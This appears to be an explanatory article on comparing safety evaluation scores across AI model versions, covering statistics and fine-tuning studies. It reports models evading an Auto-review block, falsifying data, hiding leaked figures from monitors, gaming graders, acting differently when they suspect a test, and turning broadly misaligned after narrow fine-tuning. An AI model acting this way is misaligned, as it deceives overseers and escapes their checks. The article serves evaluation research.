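Grading errors matter more when a test allows many attempts. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series, so a single safe answer wrongly marked as harmful makes it fail. A grader that made this mistake on 0.1% of safe answers would fail a perfect model in about 10% of 100-attack series. OpenAI expected more variation at high numbers of attempts and called its August results "directional rather than definitive".

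The definition of a failure can also broaden. For the Astra card, OpenAI increased the number of categories of misaligned behaviour it tracks in coding sessions from 6 to 11, so a model could be flagged more often without behaving any worse.

A verdict such as "below the threshold" depends on where the developer's policy sets the threshold. In 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help people who want to make these weapons, and it now covers models that can replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy itself. If the new threshold is harder to reach, a model could fall below it with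 abilities that would have put an earlier model above the old one.

A model's safety score can depend on how much it reasons before answering. In May 2025, Opus 4 gave harmful answers to 2.08% of harmful requests in its standard mode and to 1.06% when it reasoned at length. Anthropic reports both figures and an overall average. A reader who compared one model's standard score with another's extended-reasoning score could conclude that harmful answers had fallen by about half, even if the two models performed the same in each mode. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, but many of the alignment results in the Astra card come from the highest setting.

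Scores depend on scaffolding, the software and instructions around a model that let it work as an agent. OpenAI tested several models in simulated offices, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Without the policy, 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's ended in an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The gap shrank from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0 because GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, depended much more on the policy. A comparison without the policy therefore exaggerates the difference that users would see.

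A developer can check its scaffolding by reproducing a published result. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 with its own setup and got 29.0%, compared with 30.0% on the public leaderboard. This is good evidence that the two setups are equivalent for Opus 5. Anthropic used the score OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, so the check doesn't cover that score.

When Anthropic repeated the biology prompts from its May 2025 test with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer, which raised Opus 4's overall score from 98.43% to 98.76%. Opus 4.1 also scored 98.76% in August on the revised English prompts, but the match is a coincidence because both the systems and the tests were different.

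Safeguards can also lower a score. When Zapier, an automation software company, tested Claude Opus 5.5 during early access, each safeguard intervention counted as a failure because, Anthropic explains, no other model was available to take over. The score therefore understates the performance a customer would get.

Scores can differ because the tests allow different numbers of attempts. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, averaged over single queries, so it failed 0.21% of the time. Gray Swan, a security company, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If a model fails with probability *f* on each independent attempt, it fails at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is about 3.1% for a 0.21% failure rate and 15 attempts. The number of attempts therefore explains part of the difference, and Gray Swan's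 attacks were probably harder too.

A score based on few test items is uncertain. Anthropic used a larger sample when it reran the impossible tasks in 2025, which slightly changed the rates it had reported for minimal instructions.

Scores reported under the same model name may come from different versions of the model. Developers sometimes test a near-final checkpoint, or a version without the usual refusals, and report the result under the released model's name. An older model can also change after its release. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of earlier models, and warns that these scores may differ from the ones it published at launch.

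GPT-5.5 Instant was updated twice between its launch and its replacement. The August card shows that on three tests, GPT-5.6 Sol looks better or worse depending on which version of GPT-5.5 Instant it is compared with. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
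| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |

The new model scored higher than the launch version on all three tests but lower on all three than the June update, the model people were using, and OpenAI found each decline statistically significant. OpenAI used the June update as the baseline, which was the right choice for users. But the health table in the same card has only one column for GPT-5.5 Instant and doesn't name the update, so the 15.6-point gain on HealthBench Professional may be measured against an older version.

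### Prompts chosen because they defeated the older model

Even when two models take the same test, the way the test was made can put one of them at a disadvantage. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts. OpenAI had instructed attacking models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is partly a result of how the prompts were written.

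Suppose two models are equally safe, and 100 out of 1,000 attacks succeed against each. Fifty of those attacks succeed against both models, and the other fifty are different for each. If a tester keeps only the 100 attacks that succeeded against the older model, the older model resists 0% of them and the newer one resists 50%. The newer model then appears far safer, although both resist 90% of the full 1,000.

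OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low refusal rates are expected for this reason and don't represent their performance in real use. It also took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, in case Astra had only learned to recognise the attackers used in its training.

OpenAI doesn't give separate results for the two halves, but the overall refusal rate implies a minimum for the held-out attacker. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it must have refused 94.6% of the held-out attacker's prompts to reach 97.3% overall. On the cybersecurity set, where it refused 91.5% overall, the minimum is 83%. Astra's resistance therefore extends beyond the attackers used in its training.

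The held-out attacker does not remove the advantage from prompt selection, because its prompts were also aimed at earlier models. A separate biology test gives some idea of the size of this effect. On its most severe requests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%, a gap of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 91.5 on the jailbreak set. Failures fell by about 96% on the biology test and 97% on the jailbreak set, so the improvement is probably real and large. The 91.5-point gap mostly reflects how hard the jailbreak prompts were for the older model.

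Other tests also favour new models, but less strongly. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake. Its tests of disallowed content also focus on cases that existing models handled badly. Such tests are useful for checking whether a known weakness is gone, but they miss weaknesses the update introduced. A better comparison would include prompts that defeated the new model, or let an attacker adapt to each model separately. OpenAI also tested Astra against held-out attackers that adapted to its answers, and again found an improvement.

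### What a re-run baseline repairs

Retesting the older model removes most of the differences between cards. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. It included new scores for Astra, which it had tested on the earlier versions less than three weeks before.

One of these tests concerns Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model can block a risky command. The test begins just after a command is blocked and records whether the model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the original test and 7.3% in the updated one. In another test, which tempts a model to attack a system outside its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 55.4% in the original version to 59.6% in the updated one. Astra made no such attempts in either version of either test.

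Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore remained after the change, but smaller differences might not have. GPT-5.6 Luna tried to get around Auto-review in 4.3% of runs in the updated test. That rate would seem about the same as Sol's original 5%, but it looks noticeably lower than Sol's updated 7.3%.

Ratios have the same problem. On a test of misleading reports about coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 4 times Astra's in the original version and nearly 8 times GPT-6 Sol's in the updated version. These ratios come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol misleads users half as often as Astra.

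### Replaying the same work with two models

Real use is harder to compare than a fixed test, because people give different models different work. If they save the most difficult jobs for the newest model, it has more opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI avoids this by replaying past coding sessions from inside the company:

1. It selects sessions whose conversation and files it can reconstruct, and in which the model used at least one tool.
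2. It keeps everything before the last turn and has each model write its own final turn, using the normal Codex software and that model's own system prompt.
3. Another AI model simulates the tools and can run code in a copy of the workspace.
4. A monitor rates any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

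Over 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at level 3 or above, 36% fewer than the 66 GPT-5.6 Sol received. In an earlier replay of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. GPT-5.6 Sol's flag rate was nearly the same both times, at 0.131% and 0.135%, which suggests that the two sets of tasks were about equally likely to elicit flagged behavior. Readers can therefore roughly compare Astra with GPT-6 Sol by using GPT-5.6 Sol as a shared baseline, although with so few flags, chance could account for part of the difference.

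Flags rose in some categories even though the total fell. GPT-6 Sol had more flags for moving data where it should not go, and Astra had more for searching for passwords and other credentials. A company that worries mainly about leaks would care more about those categories than about the overall drop.

A replay also covers only the last turn. Each model continues a conversation that other models helped create, so the test can't detect problems that a model's own early decisions would cause later. The simulation is imperfect too, though when OpenAI had a judge model pick the real session from a pair, the judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

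A more serious doubt concerns the monitor, which judges misalignment from the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and reveals less about misbehaviour. Some of Astra's 53% drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since many serious cases involve conspicuous actions. OpenAI has not published the same measurement for GPT-6 Sol, so readers can't judge how much the problem affects its result.

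### When the models suspect a test

One model may also be more likely than another to recognize the same test as a test. In the replay, the written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's runs, 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8.83% of Astra's, compared with 0.75% in the original sessions. If evaluation awareness makes models behave better, the newer ones have an advantage that would disappear in real use.

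OpenAI checked this by removing every task in which any of the three models had expressed such a suspicion. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% across all tasks. In the earlier replay, removing such cases increased Astra's advantage from 53% to 57%.

A rough calculation also suggests that open suspicion had little effect. GPT-6 Sol expressed suspicion in about 2,400 tasks. If it had behaved in those tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol did on average, it would have received about 3 serious flags in them, compared with a gap of 24 serious flags between the models. The estimate of 3 would be too low if the tasks that arouse suspicion are also the most tempting, which is plausible.

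However, OpenAI's check covers only suspicion that a model states, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would remain in the comparison. The check is weakest for Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning.

In more contrived tests, open suspicion of being tested is too common to ignore. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Despite this difference, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given Astra's awareness of the tests and the limited time available.

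### When the test measures the wrong thing

Re-running the baseline makes a comparison consistent, but the test must also measure what it is meant to measure, which researchers call construct validity. A thermometer with a faulty scale can still show which of two rooms is warmer, but one that responds mostly to sunlight can get the order wrong, however carefully someone repeats the reading.

In one task from its monitoring tests, OpenAI found that both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked confidential figures and tried to hide the leak. Monitors that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often, so Astra got the better score. Astra was no less intent on hiding the leak, but it put the figures in conspicuous coded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as image captions. The score therefore depends on how clumsily a model hides things as well as how open it is, and a later model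 could score worse just because it is more skilful at hiding them.

The alignment results for Claude Opus 4.8 are open to a similar objection. Anthropic based its conclusion that the overall risk was very low partly on the model's written reasoning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader in ways the task did not intend. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it was adapting its behaviour to a grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. Anthropic regarded some of these as harmless, and the method is still preliminary. But if the internal figure is closer to the truth, a lower written rate in a later model could mean that the model tries to satisfy graders in unintended ways less often, or only that it writes about doing so less often.

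Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.8's internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, and the model then became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and to deceive. Its usual scores may therefore reflect how it behaves when it believes it is being tested. The evidence is not conclusive. Suppressing an unrelated pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested by a similar amount, so the interference itself may have caused some of the change in behavior.

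Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 screened training records and scored some of the alignment tests for its successor. Anthropic checked whether the judge favoured answers labelled as Claude's and found no large effect. That check would not reveal a blind spot that both models share, such as a kind of evasive answer that both would score as acceptable. The comparison is still fair if the blind spot hides the same share of failures in the old and new models, but the new model will appear to have improved if it fails in the ways the judge misses.

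Because of these objections, a comparison is more convincing when different kinds of test agree, for example when misbehaviour falls in the model's actions as well as in its written reasoning, and when judge models from another developer give the same result. The objections don't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and Anthropic disclosed most of the evidence for them.

### Checking one pair of scores

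In August 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 54.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models answer clinicians. In September, OpenAI reported 60.8 for GPT-6 Sol, an apparent gain of 6.8 points. The table shows whether the two scores are comparable.

| Question | What the cards show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer corrected either score? | OpenAI corrected Astra's scores, but lists no correction to these two | No known problem |
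| Are the questions the same? | Same test name and no stated change | Probably |
| Is the scoring the same? | Both cards deduct 1.47 points per 500 characters above 2,000 and add the same amount below it | Yes |
| Is the reasoning effort the same? | Lowest setting for August safety tests, possibly including this one; no setting stated in September | Unknown |
| Are the tools and instructions the same? | Not stated for either score | Unknown |
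| Which versions did OpenAI test? | The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol as released | Clear |
| Is there a re-run baseline? | GPT-5.6 Sol appears in the September table with 60.5 | Yes |

The last row changes the conclusion. Against the baseline in its own table, GPT-6 Sol gained 0.3 points instead of 6.8.

The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol probably belong to different versions. For severe biology requests, the September table gives the model a score of 0.943, which matches the July version in the August card, while the August version scored 0.954. However, OpenAI says that its comparison scores may come from later versions of older models, which suggests the August version. If the health table also uses the July version, the 6.5-point difference could come from the version, the reasoning effort or both.

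The right baseline therefore depends on which version a user is moving from. The scores show almost no change from the July version. Someone who used the August version in ordinary chat may see a real improvement, but OpenAI would need to test both models at the same reasoning effort to confirm it.

The 0.3-point gain also depends on the adjustment for length. Without it, the score fell from 64.1 to 59.5, while the average answer shrank from 3,228 characters to 1,573. The adjustment subtracted 3.6 points from the older model's score and added 1.3 to the newer model's. For two related health tests, OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Sol's answers were shorter than those it had used to calibrate the adjustment. At most, the two scores support the conclusion that GPT-6 Sol's answers are about half as long and that OpenAI's scoring rates them about equally good.

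## How large a change a small test can miss

Two models can take the same test and get different scores by chance, or similar scores despite a real difference. A model may answer a question differently each time, and a test contains only some of the questions the developer could have asked. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each of 40 model configurations the same 180 questions about self-interest twice. A configuration's two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed between the runs.

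In its August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says two models perform "comparably" when there is no statistically significant difference between them. By the usual convention, this means chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one more than 5% of the time. The models may be equally safe, or the test may be too small to tell them apart.

For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.906 on prompts about extremism, and the model it replaced scored 0.943. OpenAI counted this as comparable, although the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but all six scores in that row match whole numbers of safe answers out of 53. If there were 53 prompts, Sol gave five unsafe answers and its predecessor gave three, and the data are consistent with a true change in the score anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 6-point rise.

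In the tests for teenage users, Sol's score on eating disorders was 0.808, up from 0.635, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences in that group of tests. If that is correct, OpenAI could also have missed a 17-point drop.

### Confidence intervals, power and margins

A confidence interval is a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well. If a developer repeated a test many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger imaginary set, and the true difference is the difference across that whole set. The error from sampling questions matters because developers use the scores to judge how well a model hacks or refuses in general, not only on the questions in the test.

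Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Kaplan found that the smallest change a set of 35 harmful requests could detect with 80% power was 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared. One model refused 87% of the requests before extra training on sound medical advice and 79% afterwards, and the set was too small to distinguish this 8-point drop from chance. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

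A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the developer chooses a margin, which is the largest loss it will accept. The new model passes only if the data rule out a larger loss, so if the test is too small, the model usually fails instead of getting a reassuring "no significant difference". For a dangerous capability, where a higher score is worse, the margin is the largest acceptable increase. An equivalence test limits changes in both directions.

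The table shows how the two approaches differ for a safety score with a margin of 5 points.

| 95% interval for the change | Significant difference? | Loss of more than 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −14 to +6 | No | No |
| −3 to +2 | No | Yes |
| −4 to −1 | Yes, a loss | Yes |
| −12 to −6 | Yes, a loss | No |

### The Claude Opus 4.1 hacking challenges

In its abridged tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 public hacking challenges (51.4%) and Claude Opus 4 solved 16 (45.7%), a difference of 5.7 points. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √[0.514 × 0.486 / 35 + 0.457 × 0.543 / 35], or about 11.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference, from about −18 to +29 points, so the update may have made the model much better at hacking or somewhat worse. The true rise would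 have had to be about 33 points, or about 12 more challenges solved, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using a normal approximation to calculate intervals like this one when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The approximation makes little difference here, since Newcombe's method, a common alternative for small samples, gives −17 to +28. The approximation is less reliable when a model passes nearly everything or nearly nothing.

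A paired analysis, which compares the models challenge by challenge, would be more precise. Some challenges are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Only the challenges that exactly one model solved affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the new model solved, *c* the number that only the old one solved and *n* the total, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*. The totals show that *b* − *c* is 2, but *b* and *c* cannot be calculated from them.

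| Solved only by Opus 4.1 | Solved only by Opus 4 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 to +13 points |
| 4 | 2 | −8 to +19 points |
| 10 | 8 | −18 to +29 points |
| 18 | 16 | −27 to +38 points |

All four rows fit the published totals, so readers need the results for each challenge to know which interval applies. Even the first row would not establish an improvement, because two disagreements would both favour the new model a quarter of the time if the models were equally capable. But that result would reduce the largest plausible gain from 29 points to about 13.

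OpenAI publishes results for individual scenarios in its simulated network attacks. GPT-5.5 Thinking and the August GPT-5.6 Sol have 12 scenarios in common, and their results differ on only one, in which Sol failed to evade a firewall. That one difference is far too little evidence of a decline, even though Sol's overall pass rate is 9 points lower.

Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model passed it at least once in 30 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 2.3% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of getting credit, and one that succeeds on 10% has a 96% chance. An update that raised the success rate per attempt from 10% to 90% would barely change the score, although it would make the model far more useful to an attacker. The rule is a good way to test whether a model can ever solve a challenge, but a poor way to measure how reliably it does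 so.

The 30 attempts also don't provide 1,050 independent results, because a model that lacks the skill for a task will keep failing it. Averaging the attempts would still give a more precise comparison than a single try. In Miller's 198-question example, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### How many tasks are enough

Anthropic's harmless-response rates are much more precise, at 98.76% (±0.29) for Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (±0.43) for Opus 4, a difference of 1.49 points. If the printed margins are 95% intervals, which the addendum doesn't specify, the margin for the difference is √(0.29² + 0.43²), or about 0.5 points, and the interval is roughly 1.0 to 2.0 points. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider but still excludes zero.

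This result is more precise than the hacking one because it reflects about 5,500 independent answers per model, judging by the margins of error, and because scores near 100% vary less by chance than scores near 50%.

To rule out a rise of *m* in a score near *p*, with a one-sided 5% test, 80% power and independent samples, a developer needs about 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 0.842)²/*m*² tasks per model. For a 5-point rise near 50%, that is about 1,240 tasks, 35 times as many as Anthropic's hacking test had. This holds if the two models' true scores are equal. If the new model's true score is 2 points higher, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the developer needs about 3,400 tasks per model.

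Pairing replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) with the share of tasks on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 12% of tasks, about 300 tasks are enough; at 30%, about 740 are needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found a median disagreement of 12% across 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. An update that involves new training may change more answers, so a developer should measure the disagreement rate for its own models.

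Singh also gives sample sizes for equivalence tests, such as 2,164 questions to show that two models are within 2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. These numbers are too low for the stated 80% power because they are correct only for a test in one direction. An equivalence test has to succeed in both directions, which reduces its power to about 60% when the models are equal. Reaching 80% would take nearly 40% more questions.

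In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compressed part of a small Llama model's working memory and calculations, and its average accuracy fell by 0.79 points. An analysis that treated the two versions' scores as independent could not distinguish the fall from chance. A paired analysis, which counted the questions on which the two versions disagreed, showed that chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 0.002% of the time.

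Disagreement alone doesn't show that a model has become worse, since rounding errors can change some answers even when a modification should have no effect. But many answers can also change while the total stays the same. Singh found identical overall accuracy in 145 comparisons, and 128 of these still differed on individual questions. In a safety test, an update could fix ten unsafe answers and introduce ten new ones without changing the score.

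### Do developers state a margin in advance?

Neither Anthropic's Opus 4.1 addendum nor OpenAI's August card states how much loss would be acceptable. Anthropic reports no significant differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on the tests for ruling out ASL-4. The two models' scores on the creative biology test were almost equal, but each had a margin of 0.09. If those are 95% margins and the samples are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.12 to +0.14.

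A margin may be unnecessary if even the top of a model's interval is far below an absolute capability threshold, but the creative biology test has no clear threshold.

Singh checked 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, published in research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documents. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or question-by-question results for the tests behind it. The claims are about compression, but they have the same logical form as claims about safety updates.

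Researchers sometimes calculate a bound after seeing the data. Kaplan does this and acknowledges that the 5-point reference value was not fixed beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such results exclusion bounds because they rule out effects too large to fit the data but do not show that the remaining possible effects are small enough to ignore.

Setting a margin before testing is practical. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points and compared models on 635 rules. GPT-5.3-chat, with some added software, met the margin for equivalence with GPT-5.2. The best GPT-4.1 setup failed because it would have needed a margin of 12 points. Setting a margin also doesn't require new statistics, since every method in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, is decades old.

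The right margin depends on the starting score. A five-point margin may be reasonable for a hacking test with scores near 50%, but for a model that answers 98.76% of harmful requests harmlessly, it would allow the share of harmful answers to rise about fivefold, from 1.24% to 6.24%.

### Many comparisons at once

In the August card, OpenAI reports 21 safety scores for each of two new models, covering disallowed content, teenage users, images and simulated conversations. That allows 42 comparisons with the previous model. If nothing had changed and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, OpenAI would expect about two false alarms. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one would be 88%. The card doesn't mention any adjustment for the number of comparisons.

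The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It prevents most false alarms but makes real losses easier to miss. With 42 comparisons, a developer needs about twice as many prompts to keep the same chance of detecting a real loss. In safety testing, a missed loss usually matters more than a false alarm, which the developer can check by rerunning the test on new prompts.

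Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a model must pass in every category, extra categories make it harder for a safe update to pass, without making it easier for an unsafe one. With 80% power in each of 21 independent categories, an unchanged model would pass them all less than 1% of the time. Combining the categories into one score increases power but can hide a loss in one area. In a preliminary experiment by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven clearly changed.

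### Small losses that add up

Losses, like gains in capability, can build up unnoticed when a developer compares each version only with the last. With a margin of 5 points, six updates that each lose 2 points can all pass, even though together they lose 12. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that a bound on one step doesn't limit the slow build-up of smaller effects over many steps.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They simulated a diagnostic program with two measures of accuracy and a margin of 5 points for each. Every proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures switching roles each time. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version,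 both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

Comparing every update only with the original program also worked badly. In a second simulation, the program improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. By then the original was so easy to match that the rule approved almost every update, including some that lost much of the earlier gain. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each update with all previously approved versions and limiting the total number of mistaken approvals over time. This rule is stricter, but in the second simulation the simple comparison with the last version gave the best average accuracy.

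An accumulated loss is also easier to detect than the small losses that make it up. Near a score of 50%, a developer needs about 9,800 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss, but only about 270 for a 12-point loss, the total after six updates that each lose 2 points. If the developer keeps the original model and re-runs it alongside the sixth update, it can detect with a few hundred tasks a decline that it would probably have missed at every step.

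## Experiments on how small training changes alter safety behaviour

A developer that applies an old safety finding to an updated model assumes that a little more training changes safety only a little. Researchers have tested this assumption by fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, and measuring their behaviour before and after. Safety barely changed in some experiments, but in others it changed so much that the size of a training run is a poor guide to its effect.

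### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models with a single pass through datasets commonly used to make models more helpful. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade.

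| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage varied by category. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a test that left them out would have overstated safety. Larger learning rates, which make each training step change the model more, generally did more damage, but extra passes through the data did not always add to it.

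Mixing safety examples into the training data helped only partly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca, the best mixture lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and doubling the number of safety examples from there did not lower it further. Qi and colleagues had expected an incomplete repair, because the original models had undergone much more thorough training based on human feedback.

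Both models are now old, but later work supports the general finding. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports a loss of safety after training on harmless data, and that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning can also change with the choice of safety test and grader. The exact size of a safety loss in any one experiment is therefore less reliable than its direction.

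### Emergent misalignment

Qi and colleagues measured whether models would comply with harmful requests. In February 2025 another group reported that training a model on one narrow task made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect the group called emergent misalignment. The peer-reviewed account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

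In "Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs" (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new examples. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and advice to have a husband killed.

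Three comparisons help to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not show the effect.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, in conversations where the user had openly asked for it (for a class, say), did not show similar misalignment either.

The third comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model is influenced by the intent the examples imply. If they are right, a developer can't judge the safety of a training set by checking each answer for forbidden content.

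After training on insecure code, weaker models almost never gave misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. When the researchers required answers as Python code, which resembled the training data, misaligned answers became more common in all of these models, including some that had seemed unaffected.

### Later tests of the finding

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o but not consistently in open models. They trained 12 open models twice each, using different random seeds (starting values that set the random parts of training). Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once.

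Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, which cancels out any loss of safety that both kinds of fine-tuning would cause. By this measure, ten of the 12 models showed no consistent emergent misalignment, but the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning left their safety intact. The result also depended on the subject of the training data, since all 12 models did worse on the alignment test when trained on reckless medical advice instead of code. The test includes questions about human safety, so some of that decline may come from the models giving the kind of advice they had just been trained to give.

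They also pointed out that Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions behind the original 20% figure after seeing that the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The widest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 items in all. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

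Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for worsening that the training used up. A model that went from 60% deceptive answers to 80% would score 0.5.

Scores averaged over all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The Qwen result may have a technical cause. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-ons to each model without changing the original weights, and in Qwen the add-ons did not reach part of the mechanism that combines information across a text. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, which is a real limitation because Schreiber and Goldstein's results often changed with the seed.

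The control runs are the most encouraging part of the study. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed. Qi and colleagues found much larger changes after training on harmless data. This study used newer models, gentler training and different tests, and it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

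### Whether careful training avoids the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They tested the models at intervals during 40 steps of training. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task by the last checkpoint with no significant loss of alignment. For GPT-4o, where they had no access to checkpoints, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

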